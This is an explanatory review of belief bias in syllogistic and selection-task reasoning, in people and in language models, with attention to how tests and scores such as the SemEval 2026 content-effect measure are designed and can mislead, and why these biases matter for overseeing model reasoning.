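# Content effects in human and language model reasoning, and what they mean for oversight

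## How belief interferes with human reasoning

A content effect is a change in reasoning performance that occurs when a problem's subject matter changes but its logical form doesn't. The best-studied example is belief bias, in which people accept arguments with believable conclusions, and reject arguments with unbelievable ones, more often than logic warrants. Psychologists have reported it since the 1920s, mostly using short formal arguments called syllogisms. Other research uses Wason's selection task, a card puzzle that most people fail in its abstract form but many solve when it concerns something familiar. Researchers now give both kinds of problem to language models, taking their hypotheses largely from the human experiments.

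### Validity and believability

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. A conclusion is believable if it agrees with what people know or believe about the world. Valid and invalid arguments can each have believable or unbelievable conclusions, which gives four combinations. The table shows a syllogism for each. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate three terms by "all", "some", "no" or "some are not". The invalid pair comes from *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, a study of reasoning in autism.

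| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All mammals breathe air. All dogs are mammals. Therefore all dogs breathe air. | All mammals can fly. All dogs are mammals. Therefore all dogs can fly. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The argument about roses has the same flaw as the argument about mice, because the two have exactly the same form. Plenty of things need water without being flowers, so the premises don't establish that roses are flowers. The argument sounds fine because we already know that they are.

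The arguments about flying dogs and watered roses are conflict items, meaning that they are either valid with an unbelievable conclusion or invalid with a believable one. A person who ignored the premises and asked only whether the conclusion is true would still judge the other two arguments correctly.

### The 1983 experiments

Many early studies of belief bias were weak. Some reported small effects without significance tests, and others used badly worded problems. Misread premises could also explain the errors. People often read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", and can then reach a wrong answer by valid reasoning. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, designed their materials to rule out that explanation.

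The experimenters started from a valid form: no A are B; some C are B; therefore some C are not A. Reversing the conclusion to "some A are not C" makes the argument invalid. Swapping the terms within either premise doesn't change its meaning, so a reader who does this won't be led into error. The experimenters then chose contents that made the conclusion sound true in one order and false in the other. For example, "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is believable, but "some cigarettes are not addictive" is not. A separate group of 32 people confirmed the difference by rating believability on a seven-point scale. The believable conclusions used in the first experiment had average ratings between 5.75 and 6.44, and the unbelievable ones between 2.75 and 3.81.

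Twenty-four undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each solved four problems, one of every combination. The premises sat inside a passage of about 80 words in the style of a current affairs article. The instructions told participants to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two further experiments repeated the design with variations. These are the percentages of people who accepted the conclusion:

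| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Average, weighted by people | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Later publications give different figures for the 1983 result because some quote the first experiment and others the average. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reports the first experiment's figures. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* in effect does the same, giving 90% for invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The average is safer to cite. Each rate in the first experiment is based on only 24 answers, so one person's answer changes it by about four points, and neither later experiment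 came near the first's 92% for these invalid arguments.

Variations in the procedure ruled out several simple explanations for the bias. In experiment 2, some participants saw the premises without the article, some thought aloud while solving, and some did not have to explain their answers; the groups did not differ reliably. Experiment 3 used a second arrangement of the terms and told people twice to answer "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed. Two thirds still accepted the invalid believable arguments. People also accepted more valid than invalid conclusions in every experiment, so they were doing some reasoning, but their beliefs interfered with it.

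### Why invalid arguments with believable conclusions mislead most

In the averaged figures, a believable conclusion raises acceptance of valid arguments by 33 percentage points and of invalid arguments by 61. Most later theory is an attempt to explain that difference.

One reason is that someone who reasons through a valid argument finds that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, however odd it sounds. The invalid arguments in these experiments don't constrain the reader in this way, because their premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Most readers will think of alcohol and gambling, which make the conclusion true. To see that it does not follow, they have to imagine a world in which the only addictive things are expensive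 cigarettes and the cheap ones are not addictive. A person who takes "fits the premises" to mean "follows from the premises" will not look for such a counterexample. Psychologists call this error misinterpreted necessity.

Evans and colleagues considered two other possibilities. People might closely examine only the conclusions they dislike, or the materials might have been unbalanced. The believable conclusions scored near the top of the scale, but the unbelievable ones scored only about a point below the middle, so belief may have pushed people towards "yes" more strongly than towards "no".

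The thinking-aloud recordings allowed a partial test. If people scrutinise only unwelcome conclusions, they should stop at a believable conclusion and go back to the premises for an unbelievable one. They did so only slightly. The share who mentioned the conclusion and neither premise was 43% for believable problems and 38% for unbelievable ones, a difference far too small to produce the gap in the table. And people who visibly worked from premises to conclusion still sided with belief on 54% of the invalid believable problems and 30% of the valid unbelievable ones. The remaining explanations are misunderstood necessity and lopsided materials, which the experiments could not separate. In experiment 3, where the instructions stressed necessity, the interaction between logic and belief was weaker and just missed statistical significance, as one would expect if misunderstood necessity was part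 of the problem.

A reviewer of the 1983 paper suggested that people might have been objecting to the premises, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise or premises that contradict each other. The paper's response was that most people started from the conclusion on these problems, and that 70% of those who started from the premises accepted the argument.

### Competing explanations

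On the dual-process view, a quick, effortless process produces an answer from belief, and a slower one works through the premises and may override that answer. This view predicts that people will show more belief bias when they have less time to think. People who must answer within ten seconds do show more of it, and they make fewer logically correct decisions. The view also predicts that the most biased people will answer quickly. In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) sorted participants into three groups by how far they followed logic, and found that the low-logic, high-bias group did respond rapidly.

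The division between quick belief and slow logic is less clear than it once seemed. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* reviews experiments that ask people to judge quickly whether a conclusion is believable. People are slower and make more errors when the argument's validity conflicts with the conclusion's believability, which would not happen if they always processed logic too late to affect a quick judgment. Some of this apparent logical intuition is a response to simpler cues, though. In the experiments of *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, pseudo-logical arguments, which offer matching cues in place of real validity, shifted people's belief judgments about three quarters as much as logical arguments did. Time pressure reliably makes people more biased, but it does not follow that the quick process is insensitive to an argument's structure.

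**Selective scrutiny** is the hypothesis that people accept conclusions they agree with without checking the argument, and check the argument when they disagree. The strict version predicts that people will accept believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument is valid. This held in experiment 1, where people accepted 92% of both valid and invalid believable arguments. But they accepted 86% of valid and 66% of invalid believable arguments in experiment 2, and 91% and 67% in experiment 3. A milder version, selective processing, holds that people look for confirmation of a believable conclusion and for a refutation of an unbelievable one. It predicts that belief should matter little for valid arguments, since these have no refutation to find.

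**Mental models without a search for counterexamples.** Johnson-Laird (1985) proposed that people reason by imagining situations in which the premises hold. An inference is valid if no such situation makes the conclusion false, and people commit fallacies when they don't search thoroughly for one that does, largely because working memory is limited. People stop searching if the first situation they imagine agrees with a believable conclusion, but they keep searching if the conclusion is unbelievable. The cigarette example above shows how this produces the 71%. This difference in searching does not by itself explain why people rejected 44% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved, because a valid argument has no counterexample to find. People also seem to be directly reluctant to endorse a conclusion they believe is false.

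**A shift in willingness to say "valid".** Most of the explanations so far imply that people tell valid from invalid arguments better when conclusions are unbelievable. The 1983 averages seem to support this, since the gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments was 18 points for believable conclusions and 46 for unbelievable ones. But such a gap is a poor measure of how well people tell the arguments apart, because it also depends on their general leaning towards one answer.

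In *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000) tried to separate belief's effect on reasoning from its effect on response bias. In their model, a person detects that a valid argument is valid with probability D, and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability g, so the chance of accepting it is D + (1 − D)g. An effect on reasoning would change D, and response bias would change g. They reanalysed 22 studies and found the usual acceptance data too sparse to decide between the theories. Their own experiments, which collected richer data, did not rule out an effect on reasoning.

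In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit applied signal detection theory, in which every argument produces some feeling of strength and a person says "valid" when that feeling passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the ability to discriminate valid from invalid arguments is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of valid arguments accepted, F is the share of invalid ones accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In one of their experiments, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The raw gaps of 25 and 36 points suggest better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions, but the d′ values of 0.80 and 0.94 are much closer to equal. Their fuller analysis, which used confidence ratings, found that belief moved the threshold without changing discrimination.

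Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied in 2011 that belief bias is more than response bias. They argued that the relation between the two acceptance rates is a straight line when people answer yes or no, as they do in most studies. Dube's group responded, and *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) later supported its position with a two-step version of the signal detection model. The 1983 averages do not fit the response-bias account especially well, because the simple formula gives a d′ of roughly 0.65 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. However, those averages pool data from 120 people, and pooling can distort d′.

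The most thorough analysis so far is by Trippas and colleagues, including Kellen and Dube, who had been on opposite sides of the exchange. They reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, modelling each person and each problem form separately. Discrimination was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with almost completely overlapping uncertainty. That supports Dube's group on average, but the pattern differed between participants. In one large study, participants had also taken a three-question test on which people do better if they distrust their first answer. Those who got at least one question right discriminated better when conclusions were unbelievable (1.38, against 0.91 for believable ones), while those who got none right showed no such advantage (0.49 against 0.55). The better reasoners therefore behaved roughly as the mental-models account predicts.

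The term "response bias" is also slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Trippas and colleagues point out that these data would look the same whether people lowered their threshold for accepting believable conclusions or every believable argument felt stronger to them. In either case, telling people to be stricter would make them reject more arguments, both good and bad, without helping them tell the two apart.

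The dispute has a practical consequence for a very common measure. Many studies compare accuracy on items where logic and belief agree with accuracy on conflict items. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, worked out what that comparison contains. With B for believable and U for unbelievable, and equal numbers of valid and invalid problems, the difference in accuracy is

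½[(H_B + F_B) − (H_U + F_U)].

The accuracy gap between "agreeing" items, where belief and validity point to the same answer, and "conflict" items, where they don't, equals how much more often people say "valid" to believable conclusions than to unbelievable ones. One demonstration used abstract problems, with no believable content, from an experiment in which one group heard that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another heard that 15% were. Labelling the first group's problems "believable" and the second's "unbelievable" gave 74% accuracy on the "agreeing" items and 44% on the "conflict" items. Such a gap shows that something other than validity affects people's answers, but it cannot show that their reasoning got worse.

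### The selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the other standard puzzle in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one face and a number on the opposite face. The faces you can see show A, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has an A, then it has a 3 on its other face. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule holds.

The rule has the form "if p then q", where p is the A and q is the 3. Only a card with p and without q can break it. One must therefore turn the A, which might not have a 3 on its back, and the 7, which might have an A. The K cannot break the rule, because the rule applies only to cards with an A. The 3 cannot break it either, because it is consistent with the rule whether or not there is an A on its back. The standard answer is therefore p and not-q, the A and the 7. Many people choose the A and the 3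 instead, or only the A.

In the drinking-age version, each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 18. Most people correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, which are again the p and not-q cards. Both rules have the form "if p then q", but the bar rule is deontic, meaning that it concerns what people must or may do, while the letter rule is descriptive and concerns what is the case. Researchers have long disputed why people do better on the bar version, including whether the cause is familiarity or the policing of a social rule.

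The standard answer assumes that the rule applies in only one direction. Someone who also takes it to mean that every 3 has an A behind it has good reason to turn all four cards, since any of them could then break the rule. A wrong selection can therefore come from sound logic applied to an unusual reading. Klauer, Stahl and Erdfelder (2007) built a mathematical model of all 16 possible selections, with separate parts for how people interpret the rule and which inferences they draw from it. A syllogism that asks only for "valid" or "invalid" leaves less room for differences in interpretation, although people have long been known to misread premises.

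### Language models and oversight

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing text piece by piece. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In oversight, people or other models check a model's reasoning and answers.

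Language models learn from text full of human beliefs, so there was reason to expect belief bias in them too. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* began with the hypothesis that the 1983 findings on syllogisms would also hold for language models. The effect still appears in later models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The average gap across all 14 was about 11 percentage points, but the gap was 47 points for a small Llama model and less than one point for GPT-OSS-20B.

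Overseers have reason to care how a model reached an answer even when the answer is right. Believable conclusions are usually true, so a model that judges arguments by how believable their conclusions are will do well on ordinary questions. It will fail when the evidence doesn't support an expected conclusion or supports an unexpected one, and those are the cases that need a careful check. A human reviewer with the same expectations may accept the same bad arguments.

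People's stated reasoning is not a fully reliable guide to how they reached a decision. Evans and colleagues examined what their participants said aloud and concluded that the explanations partly reflected how people had reached their decisions and were partly rationalisations. People who rejected a valid argument because they disbelieved its conclusion seldom cited both premises and tended to bring in irrelevant information.

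## How to test whether a model is judging logic or belief

A model that judges arguments by logic should give the same verdict when an argument's subject changes but its form does not. To test for belief bias, researchers write arguments with the same logical form but different content and compare the model's answers. If the test is carelessly designed, they can find a large bias in a model that has no beliefs, or miss a bias that is there.

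### Logical forms and empty classes

The first step is to decide which logical forms to use. Each of the two premises can take four forms, from "all" to "some are not", and their terms can appear in four arrangements, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible pairs of premises. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used all 64, so their results do not depend on a few forms that models happen to find easy. A narrower choice can also make sense. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, avoided "some X are not Y" because negation complicates the behaviour of both people and models. (This is a preprint of the study later published as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.)

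Some of these forms are valid only if we assume that no class is empty, which logicians call existential import. An example is the argument "All dragons breathe fire; all dragons are reptiles; therefore some reptiles breathe fire." In Aristotle's logic, a statement about all dragons implies that there are dragons. Any one of them would be a reptile that breathes fire, so the argument is valid. Modern logic reads the first premise as "if anything is a dragon, it breathes fire", which is true even if there are no dragons. Both premises could then be true in a world where no reptile breathes fire, so the argument is invalid. Of the 256 ways to combine a pair of premises with a conclusion whose terms are in a fixed order, 24 are valid if no class is empty, and only 15 if classes may be empty.

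Bertolazzi and colleagues assume that every class has at least one member. Under this assumption, 27 of the 64 pairs of premises have a valid conclusion. Both of their examples of valid arguments depend on it, including "all labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; therefore some dogs are canines." But they prompt the model only to say whether the conclusion logically follows. A model that applied modern logic, which doesn't make this assumption, would answer "invalid" to such arguments and be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

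This kind of disagreement lowers accuracy on valid arguments. If the believable and unbelievable arguments have the same forms, it affects both equally and creates no content effect, but if the forms differ, it can look like belief bias. The easiest remedies are to state the assumption in the prompt or to leave out the forms that need it. People who use someone else's dataset may have to work out which convention it follows. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) did this in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* by searching a dataset of 960 syllogisms for forms whose validity depends on existential import. They found seven examples, all labeled "valid", and concluded that the dataset follows the Aristotelian convention.

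### Believable, unbelievable and nonsense content

Each argument form then needs content that varies in believability. Lampinen and colleagues chose twelve sets of three terms and wrote four arguments with each set, one for every combination of validity and believability. For example, they used "reptiles", "animals" and "flowers" to write the valid, believable argument that no flowers are animals, all reptiles are animals, and therefore no flowers are reptiles. The other three arguments use the same terms. A model might find some topics easier than others, and sharing terms spreads that advantage evenly over the four combinations.

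The same materials also need a nonsense version. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* gives an example in which an argument about calculators, machines and computers becomes one of the same form about blargs, zimons and glorps. Nobody has beliefs about glorps, so the answers show how well a model handles the form on its own. They also reveal response bias. If a model accepts 60% of invalid nonsense arguments, accepting 60% of invalid believable ones doesn't show that belief affected its judgment. Nonsense items are therefore a baseline for believable and unbelievable ones, and belong in a separate category.

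A test's author can be wrong about which conclusions are believable. Lampinen and colleagues wrote their arguments from their own sense of what people believe, then had participants rate the conclusions from 0 to 100. Participants agreed much more with the conclusions meant to be believable than with those meant to be unbelievable, and rated the nonsense ones in between. To check models, Bertolazzi and colleagues presented 1,056 conclusions from their materials as separate statements and had each model classify them as true or false. This kind of check helps avoid blaming belief for an error when the model has no firm view of the conclusion, or has the opposite view from the author's.

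### Filling all four cells with new items

A test needs enough arguments in each of the four combinations of validity and believability. SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included a 2026 contest, Task 11, on judging syllogisms regardless of their content. Akinfaderin and Diallo find its training data nearly balanced, with 240 valid believable, 240 valid unbelievable, 234 invalid believable and 246 invalid unbelievable arguments. *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, by Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, presents a Japanese dataset built around valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Those arguments are hard for a biased reasoner, but on their own they cannot separate belief bias from response bias, because a model that called everything valid would score perfectly and one that was merely reluctant to say "valid" would look biased.

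The arguments should also be new. Psychologists' problems have appeared in articles and course materials for decades, often with the answers, so a model may have learned them in training. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new items based on the designs of the older experiments. Another precaution is to vary the wording. One training item in SemEval's competition begins "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish", a sentence unlikely to be in the data a model has already been trained on.

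Varied wording can make the right answer unclear. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, examined the 21 errors their system made on 500 of the competition's training items. Ten came from wrong labels in the dataset, nine from ambiguities and two from clear mistakes by the system. One ambiguous premise was "It is not true that any flower is a plant". Their system took it to mean that some flowers are not plants, while the label was based on the reading that no flowers are plants. The organisers seem to have removed the wrong labels from the test set, but ambiguities still accounted for six of the system's ten errors there. On a dataset like this, a sound reasoner that hasn't learned the organisers' conventions may not score much above 95%.

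### Prompt and scoring

The prompt has to make clear that the question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Lampinen and colleagues told both people and models to assume that the first two sentences were true and to decide whether the conclusion followed from them. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs* had models answer "correct" or "incorrect" instead of "valid" or "invalid", and its instructions explained that "correct" meant that the conclusion follows. But in ordinary English a correct statement is a true one, so this wording could encourage a model to judge the conclusion by its truth.

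Even careful prompts give somewhat different results, so it is worth trying several. Bertolazzi and colleagues used three wordings. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B averaged 61% accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B was far less stable when told to reason step by step. It averaged 66% on valid arguments with believable conclusions, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which means it got almost everything right with two of the wordings and almost nothing right with the third. With that third wording, it mostly answered without reasoning, despite the instruction.

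A model can be scored on the answer it writes or on the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the second approach, comparing the probabilities of "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid" after correcting for how likely each sentence was without the argument before it. When they dropped the correction, several models answered "valid" to every argument in every condition. This happened because the scoring now favoured one of the two sentences, not because the models' reasoning had changed.

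When a model gives written answers, testers have to decide how to score missing or inconsistent ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo counted any answer that their software could not read as "invalid". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs* sampled up to ten answers in some settings, took the majority, and counted ties as "invalid". Under both rules, these cases are scored as correct on invalid arguments and incorrect on valid ones, which makes the model look more biased toward answering "invalid" than it is. Recording unreadable answers and ties separately avoids this.

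### Calculating the content effect

With accuracies for the four cells, one can calculate the content effect as Bertolazzi and colleagues define it:

content effect = ½[(accuracy on valid believable − accuracy on valid unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid unbelievable − accuracy on invalid believable)].

The first bracket measures how much a believable conclusion helps on valid arguments. The second measures how much an unbelievable conclusion helps on invalid ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, its accuracies were 100.00%, 60.92%, 98.04% and 67.50%, in the order of the formula. This gives

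½[(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = ½[0.3908 + 0.3054] = 0.348.

A value of 1 means the model's verdicts follow believability completely, 0 means believability makes no difference on average, and a negative value means the model favours unbelievable conclusions. For comparison, the averaged acceptance rates from the 1983 experiments on people give 0.47. The test set for Qwen2.5-32B had 384 arguments, so chance alone could move its figure by about 0.07 in either direction. That figure is clearly above zero but not clearly different from the 0.361 of the smaller Qwen2.5-14B.

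The formula weights each cell equally, regardless of how many arguments it contains. A model that always answers "invalid" therefore scores zero, because it gets 0% in both valid cells and 100% in both invalid ones. A model that answers at random also scores zero on average. A content effect of zero is evidence of good reasoning only if accuracy is also high.

The content effect is worth reporting separately for valid and invalid arguments. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B had a content effect of 0.418, most of which came from valid arguments. Its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 29% when the conclusion was unbelievable, while the difference for invalid arguments was only 12 points. A reviewer who relied on that model should worry mainly about valid arguments that it wrongly rejects. In the 1983 experiments, by contrast, belief had its largest effect on people's judgments of invalid arguments.

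The formula is algebraically the same as the quantity that Rotello and Heit derived in research on human reasoning, so it has the same limit. It can show that belief affects the verdict, but not whether belief makes the reasoning itself worse.

### What happens when nonsense counts as unbelievable

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs*, from December 2025, shows how much the balance of a test matters. It tested 14 models from eight organisations on 160 syllogisms, using four prompt styles and three settings for the randomness of answers. Six models scored above 95%, and five scored below 70%. The paper measured belief bias as accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on those where they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 points.

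The 160 syllogisms came from 40 originals, each in four versions: as written, with nonsense words, with the premises swapped, and with both changes. The paper counted the half with nonsense words as unbelievable, so it classed the invalid ones as items where logic and belief agree and the valid ones as conflict items.

The paper does not list the size of each cell, but its totals determine them. There were 76 valid and 84 invalid items, 38 items had believable conclusions, and logic and belief agreed on 82. Only one set of numbers fits:

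| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Suppose a model answers "invalid" every time. It gets 64 of the 82 "agreeing" items right (78%), but only 20 of the 78 "conflict" items (26%). By the paper's measure it has a belief bias of 52 points, although belief plays no part in its answers. The balanced formula gives it a bias of zero. A model that always answers "valid" has a bias of −52 points by the paper's measure.

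The problem came from the nonsense items. Without them, the original materials would give cells of 18, 20, 20 and 22 arguments, and the same always-"invalid" model would show a gap of only 5 points. The paper argues that its measure controls for overall ability because it compares each model with itself. It does, but it doesn't control for response bias when the nonsense items make the cells so uneven.

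The paper's figures for recall, the share of valid arguments that a model accepts, show that several of the models had a strong response bias. The small Llama 3.2 3B had the largest reported belief bias, 47 points, and a recall of 16%. It rejected almost everything, valid or not. It also gave the same answer to the meaningful and nonsense versions of an argument 92% of the time, which would be odd if its answers depended on its beliefs.

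With these cell sizes, this leaning alone gives a model that ignores believability a gap of 0.524 × (share of invalid items it rejects − share of valid items it accepts). The paper reports the second share, and the first follows from the overall accuracy. Subtracting this gap from the reported one leaves the part that reflects a difference between believable conclusions and the rest. Dividing the remainder by about 0.72 converts it to the scale of the balanced formula, to within roughly three points. The table gives the results for the eight models that scored below 95%.

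| Model | Valid accepted (%) | Invalid rejected (%) | Reported bias (points) | Gap from leaning alone | Estimated balanced effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 98 | +47 | +43 | +5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 91 | +32 | +23 | +12 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43 | 100 | +28 | +30 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42 | 61 | +21 | +10 | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 77 | +13 | +14 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87 | 91 | +13 | +2 | +14 |
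| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 89 | 71 | −8 | −9 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 46 | −14 | −25 | +15 |

The correction changes which models look biased. The bias of Llama 3.2 3B drops from 47 points to about 5, and that of Qwen3-Next Thinking disappears. Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour unbelievable conclusions because it labels arguments valid so often, but after the correction it is among the most biased models in the group.

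Across all 14 models, the average falls from 10.8 points to between 5 and 6, and the estimate is still positive for 12 of them. The paper's general conclusion therefore still holds, but more weakly. These estimates are rough because they compare believable conclusions with a mixture of unbelievable and nonsense ones, and the arguments in different cells may not be equally hard. A proper answer would need the models' responses to each item, with the nonsense items excluded.

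The same paper concludes that models excel at logic but struggle to judge plausibility, although the researchers never asked them to judge it. Average accuracy was 82% for validity and 56% for what the paper calls natural language understanding. The researchers got the second score by re-marking each answer about validity as if it were about whether the conclusion was believable, with "correct" standing for "believable".

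Validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a perfect logician would score only 51% on that second marking. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model at judging validity, scored 52%. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest, at 74%, because it answered "incorrect" most of the time and 76% of the items counted as unbelievable. The scores don't measure whether the models know that whales can't walk. Testing that requires asking them separately, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did.

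### The SemEval score

SemEval's competition needed a single number to rank its entries. It combined accuracy and content effect in the formula

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are on a scale from 0 to 100. An entry with no content effect keeps its accuracy as its score, and a larger effect reduces it. For example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an accuracy of 96.34 and a content effect of 2.15. Since ln(3.15) is 1.147, their score is 96.34 ÷ 2.147 = 44.86.

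The content effect in this score is the average of four accuracy gaps, not the balanced formula. Two of the gaps compare believable with unbelievable conclusions, once for valid and once for invalid arguments. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, once for believable and once for unbelievable conclusions, and mostly measure response bias. The competition ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out.

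The two methods give the same number for a model with a strong belief bias and no strong leaning toward either answer. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy gaps are 39.1, 30.5, 32.5 and 37.1 points, which average 34.8, as before. But a model that always answers "invalid" scores 0 with the balanced formula and 50 with the competition's.

Something close to this happened when Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a system in which a language model translated each argument into logical notation and a solver checked it. Mistakes in translation usually made valid arguments look invalid, so the system correctly judged only 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Believability made almost no difference, and the balanced formula gives −2 points. The competition's measure, however, gave 26.28, and a reader who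 knew only that figure would think the system was heavily biased towards believable conclusions.

Kartáč and colleagues make a different criticism, which is that the score punishes noise. The test set for the main English task had only 191 arguments, or about 48 in each cell. Even a model that was equally accurate in all four cells would make a few more errors in one than in another by chance. Because the measure ignores signs, those chance differences always add up to a positive content effect. They show that its expected size is approximately

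200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (πN)),

where a is the model's true accuracy as a proportion and N is the number of arguments in each cell. For an unbiased model with 98% accuracy, this comes to about 2.3, which cuts its score to about 45. With 96.34% accuracy it comes to about 3.1. The system of Li and colleagues had a content effect of 2.15, so it showed less than an unbiased system of the same accuracy would show on average.

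The penalty is steepest when a model is almost perfect. Li and colleagues also ran a stronger model that got 190 of the 191 arguments right. Its one error lowered the accuracy of one cell by about two points, which affected two of the four gaps and produced a content effect of 1.06 and a score of 57.68. Correcting that answer brought the accuracy to 100 and the content effect to zero, for a score of 100. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reached 100 with a system that looked up each argument's form in a list of the 24 valid ones. A single wrong answer can therefore separate two systems by 42 points on this test, even if the error has nothing to do with belief.

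A larger test would help only partly. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that even with 1,000 arguments, a single error would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points. They also compared the real entries on the main task with simulated unbiased models. Only four entries had a content effect larger than chance would readily explain, but the others may also have been biased, because the test was too small to detect a modest bias.

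The balanced formula handles noise better, since chance differences can cancel, but it needs a large test too. For an unbiased model with accuracy a and N arguments per cell, the standard error is √(a(1 − a) ÷ N), or about 2 percentage points at 98% accuracy with 48 arguments per cell. Measuring the content effect to within one point, with 95% confidence, would take about 750 arguments per cell, or 3,000 in all. Most current tests are much smaller. They can detect the content effect in a model like Qwen2.5-32B when it answers without reasoning, but they cannot rank the best models by how little their beliefs affect their answers.

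## Syllogisms: how closely models' errors match people's

Researchers often write that language models "mirror" human reasoning, which can mean three things. A model may get about as many problems right as people do. Believable conclusions may help and mislead it as they do people. Or it may fail on the same problems and give the same wrong answers. One of these can be true without the others. For example, two students who each score 60% on an exam may have no mistakes in common. Shared mistakes matter most to someone checking a model's work, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it.

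### People and models on the same problems

Most later work builds on the comparison by Lampinen and colleagues. The first version of their paper, in 2022, tested only models. In 2023 they recruited people online in the UK and gave them the same problems as the models. Each of the 625 people in the first sample answered one question per task. The five models were Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Chinchilla and the two PaLM 2 models are base models, which have learned only to predict text. The other two were also trained to follow instructions.

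One task was to complete a simple inference, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The second follows from the premise, although the first is true. People and models both made too few errors on these easy problems for a useful comparison, and content had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either. However, models were less confident when the conclusion went against common belief.

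Syllogisms were harder, and people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. The strongest pattern was a tendency to answer "valid" when the conclusion was believable, even if the argument was invalid. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people leaned towards "invalid" but paid more attention to the logic, as they had in 1983. GPT-3.5, Flan-PaLM 2 and the larger PaLM 2 shared this asymmetry, but Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 judged mostly by content whether or not the conclusion was believable.

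On nonsense items, people leaned slightly towards answering "valid" but still distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones to some extent. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to accept nonsense arguments whether or not they were valid, so part of the models' readiness to accept believable conclusions was probably a general bias towards answering "valid".

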